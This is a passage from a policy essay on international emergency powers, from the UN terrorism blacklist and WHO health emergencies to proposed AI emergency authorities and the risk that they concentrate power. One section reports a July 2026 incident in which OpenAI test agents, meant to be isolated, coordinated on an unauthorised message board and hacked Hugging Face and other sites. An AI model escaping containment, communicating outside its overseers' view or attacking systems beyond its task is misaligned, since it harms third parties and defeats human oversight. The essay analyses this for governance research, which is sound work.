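The Council also began to impose sanctions on individuals. In 1999 it had ordered states to freeze the Taliban's assets, and it soon extended the sanctions to Osama bin Laden and his associates. After September 2001 the list grew quickly. Any government could propose a name, and the committee that ran the list, made up of the Council's 15 members, added it if none of them objected within 48 hours. States then had to freeze the person's money and stop him travelling. He had no hearing and often did not know the evidence against him. To get off the list he had to persuade his own government to take up his case, and then all 15 members had to agree, including the government that had accused him if it was a member.

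Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen, spent more than a year living in Canada's embassy in Khartoum because his government interpreted the sanctions as barring his flight home. In 2009 a Canadian federal judge ordered the government to bring him back and compared a listed person's position to the accused man's in Kafka's *The Trial*.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, did more to change the system. The committee listed him in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN list. He sued in the EU courts and lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it could not generally review measures that the Security Council required. In September 2008 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It accepted that it had no power over the Security Council's resolution, but held that every EU law must respect fundamental rights, including laws that carry out UN orders.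 The EU had given Kadi neither reasons nor a chance to answer them, so the Court annulled the freeze as it applied to him and gave the EU three months to correct these failures.

The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the accusations and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013. It required European judges to check whether enough evidence supported at least one of the reasons for a listing, and found too little evidence for any of the accusations against Kadi. The UN had already removed him from its own list in October 2012.

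These judgments meant that if the courts kept annulling the freezes, the 27 EU states would have to break either EU law or the UN Charter, and a listed person could move money through Europe. The sanctions only work if nearly every state applies them, so the UN Security Council had a practical reason to give way, which it did in steps. In 2006 it had already let listed people send their own requests for removal to a UN office, which only passed them on. In 2008 it began publishing summaries of the reasons for listings. In December 2009, fifteen months after Kadi's victory, it created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal. In 2011, after the second judgment in Kadi's favour, it gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations real weight.

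Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the different fates of the Council's powers to legislate and to blacklist to proportionality. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both, so the preferences of the strongest states cannot explain why the legislative power grew and the blacklisting power shrank. Legislation affected the sovereignty of states, which few people outside foreign ministries worried about. The blacklist denied named people a fair hearing, and the struggle over it peaked between 2006 and 2012, when fear of terrorism had receded. Human rights groups, sympathetic governments and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly could then argue convincingly that the harm it did was excessive.

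His explanation is persuasive but rests on few cases, and access to a court may explain as much as rhetoric does. Kadi could sue because the EU had frozen his bank account, and a court with binding power over the EU could hear him. A government that resented Resolution 1373 had no court in which to challenge it. Public argument may have encouraged the judges, but years of it had produced little more than an office that forwarded requests for removal from the sanctions list.

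### What the Ombudsperson can and cannot do

A listed person, group or company can now write directly to the Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information over at least four months, then puts the accusations to the petitioner and reports the answers to the committee. The test is whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis at the time of the review, so a person who has left a terrorist group can come off the list even if the original listing was justified.

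If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a person from the sanctions list, the sanctions on that person end after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep them or the committee sends the question to the Council itself. Before 2011, a single state could keep someone on the list indefinitely by objecting to removal. In the office's first decade, the committee never overruled a recommendation to remove a name, and most completed petitions ended in removal.

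But the Ombudsperson lacks a judge's powers and cannot make a government hand over secret evidence, declare that a listing was wrong from the start, or award compensation. The committee also lists people without giving them a hearing first. In the second Kadi case, the lower EU court held that the Ombudsperson's office did not provide effective judicial protection, though it was considering the weaker version that existed before the 2011 reform. The Ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. People under other UN sanctions, such as those on the Taliban or North Korea, still depend on a different office that forwards their requests, and on the committee members agreeing to them.

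National governments are also responsible for how they apply the list. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman whom the UN had listed, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave surrounded by Switzerland. The Swiss travel ban confined him to an area of about 1.6 square kilometres for years, even after Swiss investigators had closed their case against him for lack of evidence. Switzerland argued that the Council had left it no choice. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Switzerland had some latitude in applying the sanctions and should have done more to reconcile them with his rights. The ruling weakens Switzerland's argument, but only for people who can take their case to a court like the one in Strasbourg.

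The blacklist has outlasted the emergency that produced it. The asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo were still in force in August 2026 under a 2024 resolution, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026). The committee now adds few names. France complained in February 2026 that the committee had agreed on only one new listing in three years, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Political decisions can still remove names that the Ombudsperson cannot. The Council lifted the sanctions on Ahmed al-Sharaa in November 2025, after he had become president of Syria, and the committee removed his former armed group, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the following February.

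### SARS and the World Health Organization

SARS, a new form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. It infected 8,096 people and killed 774. The WHO's rules, which dated from 1969, were of little use against it. They covered a short list of old diseases such as cholera and plague, and the WHO could publish only outbreak information that the affected governments had approved.

Gro Harlem Brundtland, the WHO's Director-General and a former prime minister of Norway, acted without waiting for new rules. In March 2003 the organisation declared SARS a worldwide health threat. In April it advised travellers to postpone all but essential trips to Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong, and it later extended the warnings to other parts of China, to Taiwan and to Toronto. It also publicly criticised China for withholding information, although it did not normally criticise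 member states. China and Canada objected, but they worked to meet the WHO's conditions for lifting the warnings.

It is clearer that the WHO broke with practice than that it broke its own law. No member state had authorised it to issue travel warnings. Its constitution makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority" on international health, which could imply such a power. But the constitution also provides for emergency aid only when governments request or accept it. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers*, call it contestable how far governments had requested or accepted what the WHO did.

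The WHO had sought new rules since the mid-1990s, but the talks had stalled. After SARS, its officials could point to a real outbreak and their apparent success in stopping it. In 2005 the World Health Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, adopted new International Health Regulations that came into force in 2007. They cover any disease or event that might threaten other countries, let the WHO use reports from sources other than governments, and allow the Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern".

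Kreuder-Sonnen counts this as another ratchet. But it differs from the Security Council's because the states that would be subject to the new power debated it and voted for it, and each could have refused the regulations. An emergency measure that states later openly consent to is less concerning than one that lasts because its opponents cannot repeal it.

### The influenza pandemic of 2009

The first use of the new power went badly. In April 2009 Mexico and the United States reported a new strain of influenza, swine flu, and WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 25 April. She took advice from an emergency committee of 16 experts and kept all their names secret except the chair's, to protect them from lobbying. On 11 June she declared a pandemic.

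The WHO had prepared a plan for a severe influenza pandemic, with six phases and recommended measures for each. Swine flu turned out to be mild for most people. The WHO's website had associated a pandemic with "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but in May it quietly removed this wording, so that a disease could count as a pandemic based on how far it had spread. The change mattered because 22 European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if a pandemic came, and the WHO's announcement of one triggered 11 of them. Governments were left with vaccine they never used.

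The WHO published the committee's names only when the emergency ended in August 2010, and several members turned out to have ties to companies that made influenza drugs or vaccines. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly held an inquiry and criticised the WHO for its lack of transparency. The WHO's own review committee found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the decisions, but it faulted the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest. The WHO now names the members of each emergency committee at the start and discloses their interests. It also revised its influenza plan in 2013.

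Kreuder-Sonnen treats this as a rollback, but it was modest because the Director-General kept the power to declare an emergency and choose the committee. Critics may also have gone too far in calling the pandemic a false alarm. Researchers later estimated that it killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. The death toll does not excuse the secrecy, but it makes it harder to argue that the WHO invented a threat.

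### How the WHO declares an emergency now

A state that detects a possible international health emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also act on other reports and ask the state to verify them. The Director-General consults the affected state, convenes an emergency committee chosen from a roster of experts, and then decides alone whether to declare an emergency. He must consider and publish the committee's views but does not have to follow them. He can declare an emergency even if the affected state's government objects.

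A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, on matters such as screening travellers or vaccinating contacts, but these do not bind states, and the declaration brings no extra money. A state that takes stricter measures is supposed to notify the WHO and give a public health reason. The WHO has mostly advised against closing borders, but governments have often closed them anyway.

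On 23 July 2022, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that was spreading in dozens of countries where it had been rare. Nine committee members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. He was the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's backing. Tedros explained his reasons in public, and the WHO published the arguments on both sides. He ended the emergency in May 2023. The episode shows that the committee is a weak check on a determined Director-General, although the published disagreement gave outsiders a good basis for judging him.

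Each recommendation lapses after three months unless the Director-General renews it, and under the regulations none may continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations more than eleven years later, long past that limit. Polio has remained a real danger, and nobody accuses the WHO of exploiting it, but the regulations define an emergency as an "extraordinary event", which would not usually last a decade.

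Emergency powers can also be used for purposes beyond the emergency that justified them. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal give an example from April 2021, when the WHO used its COVID-19 recommendations to urge states to regulate markets in live wild animals more strictly. The advice was sensible, but it aimed to prevent future pandemics and did little about the one in progress.

States amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that spreads widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and causes serious social and economic disruption. The Director-General also decides whether to declare this level. Recommendations still do not bind states. A new committee of states helps carry out the regulations but cannot overrule a declaration.

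Any state could reject the amendments, and the United States and Italy did so in July 2025. The United States had already announced that it would leave the WHO, and argued that the amendments gave the organisation too much say over national health policy. Nothing in the text lets the WHO order lockdowns, despite fears that it could, but its advice can still put pressure on countries that are free to refuse it, as it did on Canada in 2003. States that rejected the amendments remain under the earlier version of the regulations, so the same declaration can now have slightly different legal consequences in different countries.

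People harmed by a declaration have almost nowhere to take a complaint. The WHO has immunity in national courts, and only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal therefore look to softer checks, such as reviews, inquiries by other organisations and the loss of reputation. But the Director-General appoints the members of the review committee, and the accountability section of its 2021 report on COVID-19 covered how well states had complied with the regulations, not how the WHO had used its own powers.

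### The emergency trap

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *WHO decides on the exception?*, describe a danger beyond the ratchet, which is that having emergency powers encourages an organisation to declare new emergencies. Once it can declare one, people expect it to respond whenever something alarming happens, and officials can do so more easily. Each declaration also gives officials influence they would otherwise lack. The two scholars call this the "emergency trap". They think international organisations are especially prone to it because these bodies answer to no voters and face few courts and little press scrutiny.

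They see swine flu as the main example. The new regulations made it easy to declare an emergency, and the secret committee kept outsiders from questioning the declaration until most of the money had been spent. The case fits their argument, but the WHO's later record is mixed. It declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024. In 2013 it convened a committee on MERS, another respiratory disease, but did not declare an emergency.

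The WHO's bigger failure was acting too late. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Leaked emails later showed senior officials describing a declaration as a last resort that the affected countries might see as "a hostile act". Officials may also have remembered the criticism they received over swine flu. Organisations that depend on governments for money and access also have reasons not to declare emergencies, which the trap does not account for.

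Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen propose dividing the WHO's emergency powers rather than removing them, so that one body decides whether an emergency exists and another decides how to respond. Rome had a similar rule, under which the consul who appointed a dictator could not appoint himself. They also want limits on the permitted measures and a review afterwards by member states or lawyers. Separating the two decisions would weaken the incentive to exaggerate, because those who declared an emergency would gain no power from it. It would also take time, and a committee of governments might be even slower than Chan was to offend an affected country.

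### Heath's proposals for better decisions

In *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016), J. Benton Heath, then a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the WHO claims authority on the basis of its medical knowledge, but emergencies require political choices about trade, liberty and money. In his account, officials tend to hide those choices behind technical rules. In 2009 they presented the pandemic plan as automatic, then changed its terms when it did not fit. In 2014 they first deferred to local officials, then justified declaring an emergency by pointing to one airline passenger who had carried Ebola to Nigeria, although the disease had already crossed several borders by land.

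Heath's first remedy is to let national governments lead, with help from international networks of laboratories and health workers, unless those governments can no longer cope. The WHO would convene its committee early, before anyone knew whether there was an emergency, so that governments and experts could debate the question there. A country's capacity to respond would give the WHO a clearer basis for deciding whether to step in than the arrival of a single passenger. The WHO would also have to tell a government publicly that its health system was failing, which WHO officials were reluctant to do over Ebola.

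Heath also wants the committee to have wider expertise, so that people who understand human rights or the economy help to write advice that will affect them. He suggests that the public could comment on provisional appointments and that the membership could change as the outbreak develops. He admits that this might produce confused advice, and that medical experts might still dominate because they understand the data best.

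Heath's most practical idea is to bring disagreement into the open by having each expert write a short statement before the committee meets, setting out what the WHO should do and what evidence would change the expert's mind. During the swine flu emergency, the committee met when Chan asked it to, usually to discuss a proposal her staff had already drafted. It decided by consensus, and her draft statement circulated during the meeting. Written statements from the experts would make it harder for members simply to go along with the Director-General, and would leave a record of alternatives if the first policy failed. Heath is more cautious about opening the meetings to the public, because the real discussion might then move elsewhere.

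The mpox emergency offers some support for this. The split in the committee did not stop Tedros from acting or states from responding, so open disagreement need not paralyse an emergency body. But Heath's reforms improve decisions without stopping a Director-General determined to make a bad one, so they would work best alongside the separation of powers that Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen propose. Heath answers the worry about delay by arguing that emergencies usually last for months, long enough to revise a first decision. This is convincing for epidemics, though less so for their first few days.

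### Did assertive action save lives?

The best argument for letting international bodies exceed their mandates in an emergency is that SARS might have killed many more people if the WHO had kept to its own. Kreuder-Sonnen, who worries about such authority leaps, accepts that the WHO's intervention may have saved lives and contrasts it with the slow response to Ebola. In July 2003, less than four months after its first global alert, the WHO announced that the known chains of transmission had been broken.

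It is hard to say how much the WHO's unauthorised acts helped to contain SARS. The disease was easier to contain than influenza because patients were most infectious after they had become seriously ill, so hospitals could stop much of the spread by isolating them. Hospitals would probably have done this without a travel warning. The WHO's public criticism of China is more likely to have helped, because honest figures were essential to stopping the disease. On 16 April 2003 WHO experts said that Beijing had far more cases than it had reported. Four days later the government admitted to about nine times as many cases as before and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. The WHO was not the only source of pressure, since a Chinese military doctor had already exposed the cover-up.

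Publishing information that a government wanted to hide probably did the most good, and it was also one of the least dangerous measures because it embarrasses a government without stopping it from governing. The Security Council's blacklist froze people's assets and restricted their travel without a hearing, and the Council corrected this only after a decade of pressure. Emergency powers to inform and advise need fewer safeguards than powers to compel, and the same would be true of an AI emergency authority.

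The comparison with Ebola also supports broad legal powers less than it seems to. The WHO acted within weeks in 2003 without clear authority, but waited almost five months in 2014, when it had held explicit authority for seven years. Brundtland was willing to anger powerful governments, while the officials of 2014 hesitated to offend much weaker ones.

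## What emergency powers over AI exist or have been proposed?

The WHO had the power to declare an emergency over Ebola, though it did so late. No international body has a similar power over AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging governments to work toward a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, which gives every government the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Neither can declare an emergency or give orders.

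Two older bodies could respond to some AI disasters under their general powers. The Security Council could decide that an AI incident threatened international peace and order every state to act, as it did over terrorism in 2001. If a virus designed with AI began to spread, the WHO's Director-General could declare a health emergency. But the United States can veto any Security Council order, and it rejected international controls on AI when the Council discussed the subject in September 2026, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

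Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI, along with compulsory risk assessments before release, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The article, by a former chief of staff at the OECD, points out that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. An agency that routinely checked models would not automatically have emergency powers, but it would have much of the information needed to use them.

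### What the European Commission can order

The European Union comes closest to having an international power to stop a dangerous model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as chatbots. It can demand documents from a company and test the model itself. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a risk on a European scale, the Commission can ask the company to reduce it. It can also ask the company to restrict the model's supply in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can cancel or reduce the fine.

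These are ordinary regulatory powers, although the Commission could use them in a crisis. It does not have to declare an emergency first, so it has no reason to exaggerate a threat to gain them. The Act also requires a reason for acting against a particular model, so the Commission could not use the Act to halt AI work in general.

The Act's main weakness in an emergency is that it controls supply in Europe. A company could withdraw a model from the European market and continue developing it in California. Withdrawal would help if the danger came from the model's users in Europe, but would achieve very little if it came from the model's behaviour on the company's own computers.

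### China's emergency planning

China plans for AI emergencies within its general disaster management system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, issued a guide that applies these four phases to generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

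A technical guide cannot give the Chinese state new powers, but the state already has broad ones. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can declare a state of emergency across the country or in a whole province. The government also checks many AI services before their public release. China could therefore shut down a dangerous domestic service without a special law on AI emergencies.

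Zhang and colleagues think the existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and do too little to prevent catastrophes. They want China to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a set threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The comparison is fair, but someone still has to decide when an emergency has begun, and their proposal is not mainly about that.

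### The line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the name "super intelligence". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

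The channel was apparently not working by mid-November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was then describing it as something the coming talks in Shenzhen should establish. Trump and President Xi Jinping met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement recorded the agreement.

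The channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings, and neither government could use it to order the other to do anything. If an American company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might believe Washington had attacked it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted by The Straits Times, called a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases, but thought it unclear how either government would reassure the other. The channel is worth having, and it carries little risk of abuse because it only transmits information. A treaty with powers to compel looks much further away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

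### Preparing the response in advance

Researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, share this pessimism. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the great powers will probably accept binding rules only after a disaster, and that no existing institution looks well suited to managing one. They therefore want governments to have the text of such rules ready beforehand. Their example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials led work on a draft years before other governments were willing to adopt it, so states could agree fairly quickly in 2016 to phase down the chemicals it covered.

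An AI treaty prepared in this way would have its scope, main duties and wording settled before a crisis. It would be divided into modules, so that governments could choose the parts that fitted the crisis. States would also agree in advance on "red lines", such as using AI to design biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger a set response.

The rest of the plan is mostly national. Government institutes that test advanced AI would get a formal role in crises, and experts from allied countries' institutes would form rapid-response teams. Each government would prepare powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. It could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to judicial limits and transparency rules. Wilkinson and colleagues say they do not want a "regime of exception" that escapes democratic control. They do not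 propose an international body to declare the emergency.

Drafting emergency powers in advance has a clear advantage over the Security Council's hurried terrorism resolution of 2001, because governments and citizens can object to a draft before a crisis. But Wilkinson and colleagues would let governments postpone difficult questions about enforcement and limits on sovereignty until they approve the treaty. That approval would probably come during or just after a disaster, so governments could end up deciding on the most dangerous powers in the worst conditions. Automatic triggers also remove less discretion than they seem to, because an official still has to judge whether the condition has occurred.

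The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025; recirculated as a preprint in November 2026) calls for an international mechanism to respond to AI emergencies. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report. According to the report, states have no mechanism they could activate quickly to stop dangerous research or deployment. The proposed one could suspend hazardous research, halt deployments, and restrict the movement of money and technology.

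The report cites the WHO's Emergency Committee as relevant experience, but that committee only gives advice, so it is an odd precedent for such orders. The Security Council's asset freezes are a much closer match. The World Internet Conference proposes a stronger AI platform under the UN, mandated by the General Assembly, but its passage on emergency measures does not specify who would order them.

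### Letting auditors pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give an international network of safety institutes the power to stop AI work. The treaty would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the company was run. If the risks were found unacceptable, the network could pause development without anyone declaring an emergency.

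Computation is easy to measure, but a computation threshold does not reliably identify dangerous models. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals for international agreements set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers also keep learning to get the same ability from less computation, so any fixed threshold soon becomes too high. Most proposals therefore use a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely.

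Closer examination of a model is also unreliable. Auditors cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm, and small changes to a test's wording can change the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A worrying score does not prove that a model is dangerous, either. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers and the public, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners do better with the model's help.

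The power to pause would therefore depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that officials must show a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a treaty of their own, would make developers show that it is safe. Officials who had to prove danger might act only after the harm had begun. But hardly any developers could prove safety with today's tests, so under Miotti and Wasil's rule the institutes could pause almost any large project they chose. That rule offers more protection against an AI disaster but much less against an overbearing authority.

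### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who declares | On what evidence | What it allows | Whom it binds | How it ends | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, in force | No declaration; the Commission acts on each model | Company documents, its own tests, alerts from scientists | Reducing risks; restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU | No automatic end date | EU courts |
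| China's planning, in force | No special AI declaration; general emergency law applies | Ten incident categories and four severity levels, in a guide for companies | Warnings, response and recovery | Companies and authorities in China | A recovery phase, with no fixed date | Companies assess their own response |
| US–China channel, agreed | Nobody | No published definition of an incident | Exchange of information only | The two governments | No published end date | Nobody named |
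| Chatham House plan | Each government; no international body | Trigger conditions and red lines set in advance | Demands for data, temporary restrictions | Companies under national law; states under any treaty they adopt | "Temporary", with no period given | Courts, under rules on public scrutiny |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Network of safety institutes | Audits above a computation threshold | A pause in development | Developers in the states that join | No end point in its abstract | No reviewer in its abstract |
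| World Internet Conference framework | Nobody named in its emergency proposal | "Potential catastrophic or strategic risks" | Suspending research, halting deployments, restricting money and technology | States that take part | No rule in its emergency proposal | General arbitration, not tied to emergency orders |

The European rules and the Chatham House plan are the clearest about who would review emergency measures, since both rely on existing courts. An international network of institutes would have to create its own reviewer or leave complaints to the courts of the country that carried out its orders. The World Internet Conference's proposal lists what states should halt in an emergency but gives no test for when work may restart, which is less detail on ending an emergency than any national constitution discussed earlier provides.

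### What a declaring body would have known in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the evidence column would be to fill in. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

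To declare an emergency during the attack, a body would have had to know that AI agents were responsible, which company was running them, and whether they could still reach the internet. OpenAI itself did not make the connection until a week after the attack ended, and from 20 July it held most of the answers. Outsiders could not compare its account with an independent one until 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, when OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports.

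Reporting duties would have shortened the second delay but not the first. Zhang and colleagues describe the EU's voluntary code for AI companies, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. A company following the code would have had until 25 July. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August. California requires developers to report within 24 hours only when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a break-in at a software company does not obviously pose that risk.

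The choice of trigger would also have decided whether the July attack counted as an emergency. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Public accounts don't suggest that the attack came near this, so a trigger set at that level of harm would not have applied. A red line against agents attacking computers outside their test would have applied as soon as anyone knew the facts. Red lines like this allow earlier action, but they would also cover many small incidents, and a body that declared an emergency over each one would soon lose credibility or start using its powers too freely.

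OpenAI was already containing the agents by the time it understood what had happened, so an order to shut them down would have added little. A wider pause might have been easier to defend. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, which suggests that the July attack was part of a broader problem. An order under the EU's AI Act to withdraw a product from sale would not have covered a test inside the company. The conditional treaty's auditors would have faced a different difficulty, because the attack happened during the kind of test they rely on.

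The July attack also shows a limit of the planned US–China line. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Washington could not have told Beijing before 20 July what had happened, because OpenAI did not yet know. An international body with inspectors inside the company might have noticed the agents' messages sooner. But OpenAI's staff had access to all of the company's systems and still took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its source.

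## How could a global AI emergency authority concentrate power?

An international inspector would have needed access to unreleased models, internal systems and records of the agents' activity to spot their messages before OpenAI did in July 2026. An AI emergency authority with that access to every large developer, and the power to make them stop work, would be among the most powerful institutions in the world. Even if its founders had good intentions, somebody could use its powers for another purpose, or a well-meant halt could leave one company or country far ahead of everyone else.

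### Who would gain

A dominant member state would be well placed to benefit. The authority would have to rely on a few rich countries for most of its intelligence about secret AI projects, the engineers who could understand them, and the police and courts to enforce its orders. Kreuder-Sonnen found that international bodies take emergency powers only with their strongest members' support, and that weaker states tend to bear the burdens. The Chatham House researchers draw a similar lesson from the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks and finance ministries acted quickly, but poorer countries had to live with new rules they had little influence over.

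Strong states could also gain by staying out. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call for an international AI institution that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). If the signatories founded an authority alone, a halt would bind Canada and Germany, while the leading American and Chinese companies could keep working without requesting an exemption.

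Even honest officials at the authority could gain from emergencies, which bring staff, money and attention. This is part of the "emergency trap" that Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen described at the World Health Organization. Critics of the response to the 2008 crisis complained that it had entrenched financial regulators and other unelected experts as guardians of the system.

A national leader might use the authority's declarations to gain power at home, even without any influence over the authority. Suppose the authority declared an emergency over AI agents attacking computer networks. A president could then proclaim a national emergency, cite the global declaration as proof of the threat, and send police to search an opposition party's servers for dangerous software. A judge who doubted the president's claim would also have to question the international experts' assessment. Some governments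 used the Security Council's 2001 terrorism resolution against domestic opponents in much this way.

Domestic law may already give such a leader the powers he needs. Many American states define a disaster so broadly that it covers almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, according to *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute. A governor who declares one can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

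### How they could do it

An authority could declare an emergency that did not exist, as the Greek colonels did in 1967, or exaggerate a real one. The evidence would often be ambiguous, as today's model test results are, and people would push for the interpretation that benefited them. For example, a company that had just finished training the world's largest model would benefit from a ban on training larger ones. Public fear would make an exaggerated claim easier to believe. The Cato Institute cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this significantly or moderately likely.

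A powerful state might also stop the authority from declaring an emergency over one of that state's companies. This abuse would be harder to notice, because the authority would have no decision to explain.

Almost any halt would need exemptions. Researchers would have to go on studying dangerous models to learn how to control them, and governments would insist on defending their networks. Each exemption could be reasonable and still let somebody keep building more capable systems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a similar bargain, since it let five states keep the weapons that its other members promised not to acquire.

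The authority could also keep renewing the emergency, as the WHO did with its polio recommendations. Officials can count polio cases, but no obvious measure would show that an AI emergency was over. If no disaster happened during a halt, its supporters could say that the halt was working, as El Salvador's government does about gang killings, and if a disaster did happen, they could ask for a stricter halt. Requiring developers to prove that their models were safe before work resumed would not solve this, because no current test can prove it.

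Secrecy would make each of these abuses harder to challenge. An authority would have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret, since publishing a model's weaknesses or a weapon design would help attackers. But the people affected could not rebut evidence they had not seen, as Yassin Kadi found when the Security Council put him on its sanctions list.

Developers would control much of the evidence too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες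 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If an authority relied on such scores to declare an emergency, the company under examination could largely decide whether there was one.

Finally, officials could turn inspection into surveillance. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the UN's search for banned weapons in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as American newspapers reported in 1999. Counting the chips in a data centre reveals little about anyone's private life, but checking whether a model is helping people make weapons means reading what they ask it, and people also ask about their illnesses, legal troubles and politics. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), better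 surveillance could help catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup, but some of the technology that concentrates power could also help those in power lock in their views.

### What an exemption would be worth

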